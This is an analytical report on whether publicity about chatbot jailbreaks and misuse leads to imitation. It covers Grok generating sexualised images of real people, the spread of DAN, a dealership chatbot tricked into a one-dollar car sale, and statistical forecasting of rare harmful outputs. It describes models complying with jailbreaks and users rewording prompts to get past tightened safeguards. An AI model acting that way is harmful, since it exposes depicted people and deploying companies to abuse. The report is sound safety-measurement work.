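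A monitor that counted jailbreak prompts or blocked requests would have missed every request that Grok simply granted. To detect the surge, it would have needed to count sexualised pictures of real people, whether or not the rules allowed them.

Grok refused or ignored some requests. Reuters counted 102 attempts, and Grok complied fully with at least 21 and partly with another seven. A success rate of about one in five was enough to sustain a very large surge because each attempt was free and took a few seconds, and everyone could see the successes.

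Jailbreaks became more important after xAI tightened Grok's safeguards. The Quint found people on the Grok subreddit posting prompts that had worked and, once Grok began blocking them, discussing how to alter them. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 report by the news site 404 Media about a Telegram channel whose members jailbroke Grok repeatedly. This misuse began with the public, unlike DAN, which specialists developed and the public then picked up. After the safeguards were tightened, only people willing to work around them continued.

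Testing before release could easily have found the weakness, since a single request would have revealed it, and the May 2025 report had already done so. Civil society groups had also warned X, according to ABP Live, and one said xAI was "one step away from unleashing a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". That group was right about the kind of misuse but did not predict how many images there would be or when they would appear.

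### DAN and the press in early 2023

Nothing comparable exists for press coverage of DAN and other early jailbreaks. A good example of that coverage is the Bloomberg article *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), published on 8 April 2023. It describes a "small but growing" number of people who looked for ways around chatbots' rules, and it names JailbreakChat, where readers could find prompts ready to copy. Such an article could have created imitators without printing a complete prompt, because it told readers where to find one.

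OpenAI's reaction may have encouraged people too. A spokesperson told Metz that the company encouraged users to push the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban people who kept breaking the rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had recently shared a jailbreak post by JailbreakChat's founder and said the company was considering paying people to find weak spots. OpenAI did not say how many warnings it sent each week, which would have been a useful measure of imitation.

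The article also appeared three months after DAN began to spread, so it cannot explain that initial spread. The WildChat log begins in the same month as Metz's article, so it has almost no earlier data for comparison.

The JailbreakChat votes could still provide a partial test. The archived copies of the site that Piet and colleagues used could show whether total votes rose faster after 8 April, at least if the increase lasted more than a few days. The comparison would also need to allow for the release of GPT-4 in March, which gave people another reason to visit.

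### Customer-service chatbots

Customer-service chatbots have produced some of the most widely shared stories of misuse, but also some of the weakest evidence. In late 2023, a man told the ChatGPT-powered chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with whatever he said. The chatbot then agreed to sell him a $76,000 Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar, according to Fast Company.

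The exchange shows that the trick worked at least once. Only the chatbot's logs could show whether it drew imitators. People share funny answers but have little reason to post dull ones, so a chatbot that resisted 99 attempts in 100 could look as weak online as one that resisted none. Anyone using the logs would still have to separate people copying the trick from people who visited the site out of curiosity.

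Two stories from 2026 may not have involved a working exploit. In March, a viral post claimed that Pepper, the customer-service chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, could write software for users. Sally Evans, a company spokesperson, said that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not write code.

A nearly identical claim about McDonald's followed. Posts said its chatbot would debug computer code, and one told readers to stop paying $20 a month for Anthropic's Claude. Videos and posts on Instagram all used the same image as proof. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of the exploit and that the screenshots were believed to be fraudulent. This denial is weaker than Chipotle's because the source is unnamed and a company has an interest in denying that its chatbot misbehaved. However,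 the fact that so many accounts used a single image supports the denial, since people who had got the trick to work would normally have their own screenshots.

The McDonald's claim reportedly drew 1.6 million views and 30,000 likes, though these figures come from a summary that Grok wrote for X. A false claim can still cause a surge in attempts. If one view in a thousand had led someone to ask the chatbot for code, it would have received 1,600 requests. With a success rate of zero, the company would have seen a surge in attempts without a surge in harmful outputs.

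People certainly imitated the post, whether or not they tried the trick. Someone who wants attention can copy a successful hoax more easily than a jailbreak, because the hoax doesn't need to work. An archive of posts about the McDonald's chatbot would therefore show that a picture spread rapidly, not that a jailbreak did.

Fast Company's examples do not establish its opening claim of "a recent epidemic" of people hijacking companies' chatbots. Besides the Chipotle and McDonald's claims, it cites the Chevrolet case, which was more than two years old, and Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount without anyone trying to exploit it. The strongest recent example is Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. In late 2025, users on Reddit got around its keyword filter and used it as a free general chatbot, but the number who did so is unknown.

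### What case reports leave out

A case report shows that something happened, and sometimes how. A rate also needs a denominator, such as the number of people who could have tried it or the number who tried and failed. Case reports almost never include one, and platforms can make it hard to obtain. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into AI-made sexual images on the platform.

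The way researchers choose a sample can make it unusable for calculating rates of misuse. CIR's *Grok’d* analysed 1,625 requests collected on 7 January and found that 72% concerned images of women. The sample contained only requests for abusive images, so it can show who the targets were but not what share of Grok's users were abusive. Bouchaud collected posts without filtering for content, so they are much better for estimating how common such requests were.

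The number of stories can also rise when misuse doesn't. After a striking first case, reporters search for repeats, readers send them tips and editors are more willing to publish. For example, if a chatbot is misused 1,000 times every month and reporters notice one case in 500, they write two stories. If the first big story makes them look harder and they notice one in 50, they write 20, so coverage rises tenfold with no change in misuse.

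This kind of searching also happened in the Grok case. After the trend was famous, The Quint looked back for the first request. Reuters made its ten-minute count on the day governments intervened, and Bouchaud collected his data on 2 January. Looking back may also have missed some material, because X and its users had deleted some posts and accounts by then. Of the published counts, only the one by Conger and colleagues applies the same measure to equal periods before and after 31 December, so it is the main evidence that behaviour changed along with the coverage.

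Selective coverage can also hide continuing misuse. Reporters may ignore repeats of a familiar story, so coverage may fall only because editors have lost interest. Indicator predicted in January that the requests on X would probably peter out as the trend faded. Someone who followed only the headlines could easily have concluded that all such use of Grok had ended, but in June Bell was still reporting that sexual content dominated Grok's traffic.

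Later accounts misstated some of these figures. Indicator reported Oh's figure of 6,700 images an hour as the total for 24 hours, which made the surge look 24 times smaller. AI Forensics described all 50,000 of its posts as requests for images, although Bouchaud's original report had found only that at least a quarter were. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor calls all 3 million images in CCDH's estimate "non-consensual" (OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026)), although CCDH had not determined whether they were.

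Incident databases can also mislead researchers looking for surges, because they usually record events, and one event can be a single joke at a car dealership or several million images. If a database gained ten entries about minor chatbot pranks in the month after the Grok story, its graph would seem to show a wave of imitation, even though the ten together might involve fewer people than made requests on X in one minute.

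## Natural experiments on publicity and imitation

The counts of Grok's images show a sudden jump, but not how many images people would have requested without the publicity. A natural experiment can estimate such a number by comparing groups affected by an event outside the researchers' control with similar, unaffected groups.

Nobody seems to have published a natural experiment on whether a viral jailbreak leads to imitation. The closest evidence concerns software flaws, car thefts, suicides and forums for fake pornography.

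### How a synthetic control works

It is often hard to find a single group that resembles the affected one closely enough. The synthetic control method builds a match by combining several groups. In this invented example, a news story draws attention to one board of a forum. The table shows weekly posts on that board and on two others that the story did not mention.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4, after the story |
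|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board in the news | 100 | 110 | 120 | 170 |
| Board A | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| Board B | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Half A, half B | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 |

An equal mix of A and B matches the affected board exactly for three weeks, though neither is a good match alone. In week 4 the mix gives 130 posts and the affected board has 170, so the estimated effect is 40 posts. Comparing the affected board's week 4 with its week 3 would have given 50, because that includes growth that was already under way.

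With J comparison boards, the estimated effect in week t is

gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁X₁(t) + w₂X₂(t) + … + w_J X_J(t)]

where Y is the affected board's count and the X's are the others'. The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. Software picks the weights that give the closest match before the event.

The gap equals the effect only if the event did not change posting on the comparison boards and nothing else changed posting on the affected board at the same time. If the story had drawn people away from Board A, posts there would have fallen and the gap would have been larger than the effect.

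To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, researchers repeat the calculation for each comparison board as if the event had hit it. For every board, they divide the average squared gap after the event by the average squared gap before it. If the affected board has the highest ratio of N boards, the p-value is 1/N, so with ten boards it can't be lower than 0.10, however large the effect.

### Deepfake forums after a new law and a closure

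*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro, applies this method to two events in the spring of 2025. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. On 5 May, the website MrDeepFakes announced that it was closing because a service provider had dropped it. The researchers treat the two as a single event because they were only a week apart.

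The researchers collected 48 weeks of posts, from November 2024 to September 2025, from 4chan and two other sites they call Website A and Website B. On each site, they compared the sections where people share or request fake sexual images with sections for other pornography. On Websites A and B, they also counted newly active contributors, defined as people who had not posted there for two months. 4chan's users are anonymous, so the researchers could count only posts there.

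| Site and section | Measure | Average weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.10 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, fakes and deepfakes | New contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
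| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |

The 4chan board averaged about 10,300 posts a week over the whole period, so the gap there is roughly a third of normal activity. The gap is nearly half of normal activity on Website A and about a ninth in Website B's AI section.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro count the 4chan result as significant because 0.10 is the lowest p-value possible with ten boards. That is generous, since a board picked at random would also rank first one time in ten. The result is suggestive, but it would be weak evidence without the similar results from Website A.

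An incident that took all of 4chan offline from 14 to 25 April also complicates the comparison, because the House voted three days after the site came back. Posts on the request board and in its synthetic control both returned to their earlier trend by about 19 May, but the request board overtook its control after the vote and kept rising through May. The request board may have pulled ahead because people with requests returned sooner than people who post pictures. But a backlog of requests should clear within a few weeks, and the researchers describe the growth on all three sites as prolonged.

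The posts on that board are a reasonable measure of demand. The researchers read the opening posts of 1,000 randomly chosen threads, and 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people. They did not look at the pictures, so they may have misread some requests.

### Publicity, displacement or something else

The researchers' main explanation is displacement. When MrDeepFakes closed, its users needed another site, and Website A was a natural choice because its deepfake section also accepts only well-known people. The numbers don't fit this explanation perfectly, since Website A gained about 2,560 more new contributors over the 23 weeks than expected from its control, whereas an earlier study had found only 1,880 people who had ever posted media on MrDeepFakes. The closure could still explain much of the rise if people who had only watched on MrDeepFakes began to post on Website A, or if some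 contributors were counted twice after a two-month break.

The timing is harder to explain, because Website A began to grow faster than its control in mid-March, seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Some users may have anticipated the American law. A deadline under the UK's Online Safety Act also fell on 16 March, and when the researchers moved the event to that date, the ratio for posts rose from 79 to 635. Part of that increase is automatic, because the early weeks of growth no longer count as pre-event matching errors. The test can't separate the effect of the British deadline from that of users anticipating the American law.

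Former MrDeepFakes users are a poor explanation for the activity on 4chan. Most requests there seemed to concern private individuals, whom MrDeepFakes did not allow as targets. Posters often described these people as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

Publicity could account for the 4chan rise, since many people learned from coverage of the law and the closure that strangers online would make these pictures. The researchers withheld the names of two sites partly because naming them could bring in new users. But they did not measure news coverage, so their data do not link the extra posts to it.

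Publicity doesn't explain Website B's results well. Posts in its AI section fell slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply, which is late for a response to news from April and May. Its "Fakes" section, where pictures of real people belong, showed no unusual change. Users choose their own labels, and the AI label was fairly new, so some of the growth may be posts that would previously have had a different label. A better image generator released that spring could also have increased AI posts everywhere without affecting the other sections, and a synthetic control can't remove that effect.

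The study therefore gives good evidence that the law and the closure did not reduce activity on these three sites, and weak evidence that publicity increased it. The evidence that publicity increased activity would be much stronger if the gap had widened in the weeks with the most news coverage, which someone could still check.

For jailbreaks, the study is most relevant to crackdowns on sharing communities, such as Reddit's ban of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Unlike patching a model, which breaks the technique itself, closing a forum removes a meeting place but leaves the tools and the demand intact. The study is less relevant to how techniques spread, because people who post a request on 4chan have somebody else make the picture and don't need a technique themselves.

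### Attacks on software flaws after disclosure

News about a software flaw often contains part of the technique for exploiting it, and security companies have counted attacks for decades. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure makes attacks start sooner without changing their total number. Two older studies compare attacks before and after a flaw becomes public.

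In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, to count attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. They counted attacks on each flaw during nine periods of five to seven days from November 2002 to December 2003. At any time, a flaw was secret, published without a patch, or patched.

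The estimated effect of publication was the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next, minus the change for flaws that were still secret. On average, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48 per computer per day.

The first of these figures is fragile. It averages eight comparisons, and almost all of it comes from three in January 2003. In the largest of them, attacks on published flaws rose by only 0.31 a day, but attacks on secret flaws fell by 2.27, so the estimated effect of publication was 2.58. Only 44 of the 328 flaws drew any attacks, and a burst against one or two of them could have produced that swing. When Arora and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between flaws, the estimated effect shrank to about 0.11 attacks a day. In their most detailed model, attacks jump at publication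 and then slowly decline.

Patches also helped attackers. On average, the first attack came 40 days after publication if there was no patch, but 16 days after if a patch came out at the same time. A patch shows where the flaw is, and many users are slow to install it.

Bilge and Dumitras (2012) report a much larger figure in *Before We Knew It*. They searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. They found 18, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

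The upper end of that range should not be taken literally. Before disclosure, Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files. After disclosure, they counted detections by antivirus software, which had by then learned to recognise those files. The counting method therefore changed at disclosure, the event whose effect they wanted to measure. The starting numbers were also tiny, since 15 of the 18 flaws had hit fewer than 1,000 computers each before disclosure, and several had hit only one. The study also had no comparison group. They found a similarly large increase in the number of different files that exploited each flaw, so attacks probably did increase greatly, but the size of the increase is unknown.

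Both studies suggest that attacks rise soon after a weakness becomes public. This probably holds for jailbreaks too, but the delay should be much shorter because a published jailbreak prompt is usually ready to paste. Turning a description of a software flaw into a working program takes skill and often weeks.

Conventional software and hosted chatbots differ even more in how flaws are repaired. Of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws, 58% were still detecting attacks when the study ended, in some cases more than three years after disclosure. A single patch to a hosted chatbot prevents attacks from continuing this way, but open models are closer to conventional software because people keep copies that the developer can't reach.

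### Car thefts after viral videos

Many of the people who stole Hyundais and Kias in the United States after 2021 may not have been thieves before. If so, this case resembles a viral jailbreak more closely than attacks on software do.

Immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, were standard on 96% of other manufacturers' 2015 models but only 26% of Hyundai's and Kia's. Videos on social media showed how to exploit this weakness with everyday tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the TikTok label for the trend had more than 75 million views by February 2023, though the videos included warnings and footage of the aftermath as well as instructions.

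The longest record comes from insurance claims, in the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). It counts theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, where one vehicle year is one car insured for a year or two cars insured for six months each. For cars of all makes from model years 2011–22, the rate stayed below three from 2019 to 2024. The rate for Hyundais and Kias was close to the rate for all makes before 2020, then climbed until mid-2023. Among the Hyundais and Kias most at risk, it exceeded 37 in some months.

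As with DAN, the publicity is hard to date. Claims began to rise in mid-2020, but the best-known videos went viral on TikTok in June 2022, according to USAFacts. Thefts of other cars also increased during the pandemic. In Philadelphia, thieves took 389 Hyundais and Kias in 2019 and nearly 2,600 in 2022, a 6.7-fold rise, while thefts of most other commonly stolen models doubled. After adjusting for that doubling, Hyundai and Kia thefts still rose about 3.3-fold.

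Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, makes the same kind of comparison for the national wave. In the 15 months after the technique began to spread online, thefts of Hyundais and Kias rose by more than 600% relative to other cars. This is the best evidence here that publicising a technique can multiply its use, because the comparison removes causes that affected all makes equally. However, it is an extreme case that drew researchers' attention because of its size.

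It is less certain who the new thieves were. Fortune (2023) reported that police departments in a dozen cities said the trend was a factor in rising juvenile arrests for car theft, but that criminologists warned against attributing too much of the increase to teenagers. Young people who film themselves may also be easier to catch.

Hyundai and Kia began offering a software fix in February 2023. Cars that received it had 46% fewer theft claims than eligible cars that had not, after adjusting for differences such as the car's model and state and the driver's age. Owners who get the fix may also park more carefully, so the fix may account for less of the difference. Vandalism claims, however, were 50% higher for the repaired cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that thieves were breaking into them but failing to start them. In terms of the four factors, the success rate fell while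 people kept trying, and a count of stolen cars alone would not have shown the continued attempts.

By the end of 2023, only 30% of eligible Hyundais and 28% of eligible Kias had the fix, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by IIHS, an American road safety institute. A year later, the figure for Hyundai was 41%. If 41% of the cars have 46% fewer thefts, total thefts fall by only about 19%. Yet claims for those Hyundais had fallen by 71% from their peak, and thefts of cars without the fix were falling too. Thieves may have been put off by not knowing which cars they could still steal this way, owners may have taken other precautions, or the trend may have faded.

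Still, the decline was slow. Hyundai and Kia accounted for 14% of US vehicle thefts in 2025, down from 21% in 2023, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Fortune reported new waves of thefts whenever new videos appeared, much as rewording an old jailbreak can make it work again.

A jailbreak prompt is easier to copy than a car theft, and trying one carries almost no risk, so a viral prompt should spread faster and reach more people. It should also fade faster if the developer patches it promptly. The 600% figure can't be applied to jailbreaks, because a stolen car is useful or exciting to the thief, while many people who try a jailbreak get only an amusing answer and may not try again.

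### Imitation after news of suicides

Research on suicide has the longest history of measuring imitation after news reports. David Phillips's *The Influence of Suggestion on Suicide* (1974) examined 33 suicides reported on the front page of the New York Times and found that national suicides were higher than expected after 26 of them.

*Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of earlier studies. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rose by 13% (95% confidence interval 8% to 18%), typically over about a month. When the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30% (18% to 44%). There was no clear rise after reports of suicide in general, but the studies of those reports covered only the next few days.

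The difference between 13% and 30% suggests that details matter, but it doesn't measure how much they add. The first figure covers all suicides and the second only those by one method, so some people who would have died by suicide anyway may have switched to that method. The amount of coverage also varies widely between celebrity suicides, and more detailed reports may be more prominent.

Some evidence suggests that cautious reporting of suicides reduces them. Austria introduced guidelines for journalists in 1987, and *Assessing the impact of media guidelines for reporting on suicides in Austria* (Niederkrotenthaler and Sonneck, 2007) estimated that about 81 fewer people a year died by suicide afterwards. The uncertainty range is wide, from 13 to 149 fewer deaths a year, and other changes in Austria at the time could have contributed to the fall.

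A 13% increase means many deaths, but a jailbreak surge of that size would be too small to detect in a log like WildChat. The percentage also can't be used to estimate how many people would copy a jailbreak, because the two acts are so different. Someone can try a prompt on a whim, fail and forget about it.

The lesson about detail probably carries over, because a person who wants to copy a jailbreak needs its text or a way to find it. A newspaper that reports an exploit without the prompt gives readers less to copy, but this will have little effect if a quick search turns up the prompt or if the report names the website where it is posted, as Bloomberg's did in 2023. Leaving out the technique would have done even less in the Grok case, because any description of the requests also showed readers how to make them.

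## Forecasting experiments: extrapolating from a small test set

Before releasing a model, a developer has no logs of its use and must forecast misuse from a test set. Even if none of 1,000 test queries gets a forbidden answer, failures may still happen daily once the public sends billions of queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a way to estimate from those 1,000 queries how effective the best query in a much larger set will be at getting a forbidden answer. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models.

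### Elicitation probability

A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce 999 refusals and one full answer. The elicitation probability of a query, p, is the chance that one sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour.

Asking a model each question only once can miss many of the harmful answers it would give over repeated tries. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without a jailbreak. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

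A tester who records only whether the model refused can't tell a query with p = 0.001 from one with p = 0.0000001. Measuring p shows how likely each query is to work. The forecast uses the highest values of p in the test set and how fast they grow as the number of queries increases.

### The straight-line tail

Most values of p are tiny and none can exceed 1, which makes them awkward to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues therefore turn each one into a score,

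ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper limit. It is −2.22 for p = 0.0001, −1.93 for p = 0.001 and 0.37 for p = 0.5.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. The method assumes the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of S is a straight line once ψ is high enough:

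log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach the higher scores. The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. With 1,000 test queries, these ten are the top 1%, and the single highest score is the top 0.1%.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so

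−log n = aQ(n) + b

Subtracting b and dividing by a gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this last formula with a minus sign in front of b, which does not follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), a follow-up to the method, has the plus sign. Undoing the score gives the forecast of p for the top query in n:

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

Each tenfold increase in queries therefore multiplies −log p by the same factor, 10^(1/a). This is the power law that the paper reports.

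Jones and colleagues argue for expecting the Gumbel pattern by analogy with how a model's errors shrink as developers train it for longer. They present the analogy as intuition rather than proof, so the case for the method depends mainly on whether its forecasts come true.

### A worked extrapolation

In an invented example with a test set of 1,000 queries, the top-1% query has p = 0.0001 and the top-0.1% query has p = 0.001, so −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the tail is straight, −log p falls by a quarter of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries.

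| Number of queries | −log p | p of the top query | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.0001 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.001 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.0056 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 0.02 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 0.054 | Forecast |

The line through the two measured points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. With these values, the formula printed in the paper gives p as 98% for 10,000 queries instead of 0.56%. An error that large would have been obvious in the results, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in the calculations.

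The forecast is sensitive to the measurements. If the top-0.1% query had p = 0.0005, the forecast for 100,000 queries would drop from 0.02 to 0.006, and if it had p = 0.002, the forecast would rise to 0.06. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it, because all ten come from the same small test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main tests, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual training to refuse wrote 100,000 queries about each of 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. The researchers split the queries into small test sets and large simulated deployments, and used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both.

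These worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A baseline method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Low forecasts are worse for safety than high ones because they give a developer false confidence.

They also forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a given threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast is off by a factor of ten.

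| Forecast | Average error, straight-line method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which seems hard to reconcile with 72% of forecasts being within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. These errors were small in absolute terms because nearly all the probabilities were tiny.

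Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives a higher figure, also found in the paper, of 86% of forecasts within a factor of ten. The 86% covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, whereas the 72% averages over many settings, including test sets of only 100 queries. The 86% is also based on less data. The 100,000 queries about each substance can be split only once into groups of 900 and 90,000, so 19 substances and four models allow at most 76 forecasts.

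The probabilities were tiny because the team mostly calculated the chance that the model would produce one particular sentence containing the harmful information. The same information in other words did not count. The team did this because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute, but Angell and colleagues criticise the shortcut.

A smaller test came closer to real jailbreaking. The team sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a key term anywhere in the answer. The forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with about 3 for assuming that the highest p in the test set would stay the highest. When p passed 50% only in the simulated deployment, the method predicted this three times out of four. This figure doesn't measure how often the method would raise a false alarm.

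All these deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the test set. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked whether the trend stays linear over that range.

### Doubts about the line

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that several common distributions, including the bell curve, do not have such a straight tail. Ten points may seem to lie on a straight line even if the tail bends beyond them.

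*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how misleading a small sample can be. Zhou measured how toxic a model's answers were, with and without a disturbance to its inputs, and estimated how heavy the tail of each set of scores was. With 2,000 prompts, the two tails seemed very different, and a standard test found nothing wrong with the fit. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to about a thirtieth of that size.

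Jones and colleagues avoid part of this problem by assuming the shape of the tail and estimating only the line's position and slope, but a wrong assumption about the shape biases every forecast. After correcting for a flaw in his toxicity scores, Zhou found that the tails of four open models were close to the Gumbel pattern. For two of them, however, the estimates suggested a tail that thins out slightly faster, in which case a straight line would predict too much risk. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, because toxicity scores are not elicitation probabilities.

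Better measurements of p would help whatever the shape. Angell and colleagues temporarily make the model less safe, sample harmful answers from it, and then correct for how much more likely the change made each answer. This needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers a different sampling method and suggests using its estimates in the forecasts. No one seems to have published an independent repeat of the original chemical and biological tests on newer models.

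### Forecasting repeated attempts

The straight-line method forecasts what happens when people send more queries. A persistent attacker may instead keep repeating the same request.

The simplest forecast of the share of requests that succeed within K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, where p is the average success rate per try. This is too high if the success rate varies between requests. For example, if half of all requests succeed on 2% of tries and half never do, p is 1%. The formula then predicts success on 63% of requests after 100 tries, but the true figure is 43%, because more tries don't help with the half that never succeed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* allows for this variation by assuming that success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

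According to *Escaping Alignment* (2026), that model has been used to extrapolate from a hundred attempts to a thousand. The paper disputes the claim that success follows a clean power law in the number of attempts and proposes a different distribution. The two models can agree over the range that testers measure but diverge beyond it.

### What publicity does to the forecast

If publicity brings more queries of the kind already in the test set, only the number of queries, n, changes, which is what the method was designed to handle. In the worked example, going from 100,000 to 200,000 queries raises the forecast for the top query from 2.1% to 2.8%.

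The fitted line can greatly underestimate how common effective queries become once people copy an exploit. Suppose the test queries are questions people worded themselves, and then a prompt with a 20% success rate goes viral, as in the earlier mixed-population example. According to the fitted line, only about one query in 116 million would be that effective, but the day after the prompt is posted, it could be one in a hundred.

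The forecast fails here because it assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it is false. They hope that past queries will be representative for many kinds of risk, but acknowledge that adversaries may adapt to the model. They also note that data from a beta test can correct some of the difference but do not cover changes over time. For example, the data would not include copies of a prompt first posted after the test ended.

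The worst-query forecast may still be useful for understanding a surge. People who look for jailbreaks try many and post the ones that work, so the most successful query they try could go viral. If they try 100,000 queries like those in the worked example, the best should succeed about 2% of the time, and 50,000 people who each copied it once would get about 1,000 forbidden answers. Estimating the number of copiers requires a separate method, such as a Bass model.

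This use has two weaknesses. Skilled jailbreakers improve on near misses instead of starting afresh, so they will probably find a more effective prompt than the forecast predicts. The prompt that spreads also may not be the most effective one, as Shen and colleagues' obscure but effective prompts from 2023 show.

### Forecasts for several user mixes

One repair is to forecast each kind of query separately and then combine them in different proportions. If a share s of n queries are copies of an exploit, the expected number of forbidden answers is

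n × [(1 − s) × (average p of the usual queries) + s × (p of the exploit)]

In the worked example, the usual queries have an average p of about 0.000008 if the straight line holds for all of them. The table applies the formula to a million queries, with an exploit that works 20% of the time before a patch and 2% after it.

| Share of queries that copy the exploit | Forbidden answers | Forbidden answers after a patch |
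|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| 0.01% | 28 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 208 | 28 |
| 1% | 2,008 | 208 |

The range is wide, but a developer can still use it to plan. In this example, if 1% of queries copy the exploit, a patch that blocks nine in ten copies still leaves 26 times the usual number of forbidden answers. Extrapolating the usual queries more accurately would barely affect the bottom row, because nearly all the uncertainty there comes from the share of copies and the exploit's success rate.

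*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) already reports results this way for other problems, estimating the chance of overlong and endlessly repetitive answers under several distributions of prompts. The same could be done for jailbreaks, though choosing realistic shares would still require judgement.

If the share of each kind of query later becomes known, a developer can reweight the old test results. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this on a system that answers only when it is confident enough. When 30% of queries were outside the system's scope, the accuracy of its answers fell to 75%. Reweighting with the right proportions restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered fewer than half of all queries. Reweighting is more limited for jailbreaks, because the old data has no results to reweight for a prompt that nobody had sent.

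### Adding a copied exploit to the test set

The formula requires the exploit's own success rate, which testers can measure for a published jailbreak by adding it to the test set.

Testers should keep copies of a publicised jailbreak, such as DAN, separate from other queries, because the forecast line depends on only the ten highest scores. If a tester adds ten copies of DAN to 990 ordinary queries and DAN works better than any of them, all ten scores come from DAN, and the forecast describes that prompt alone. If the tester adds only one copy, its score becomes the highest of the ten and tilts the line. Either way, the forecast would depend on how many copies the tester happened to include.

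Even a random sample of real traffic can miss an exploit. If copies of the exploit make up 0.1% of queries, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none.

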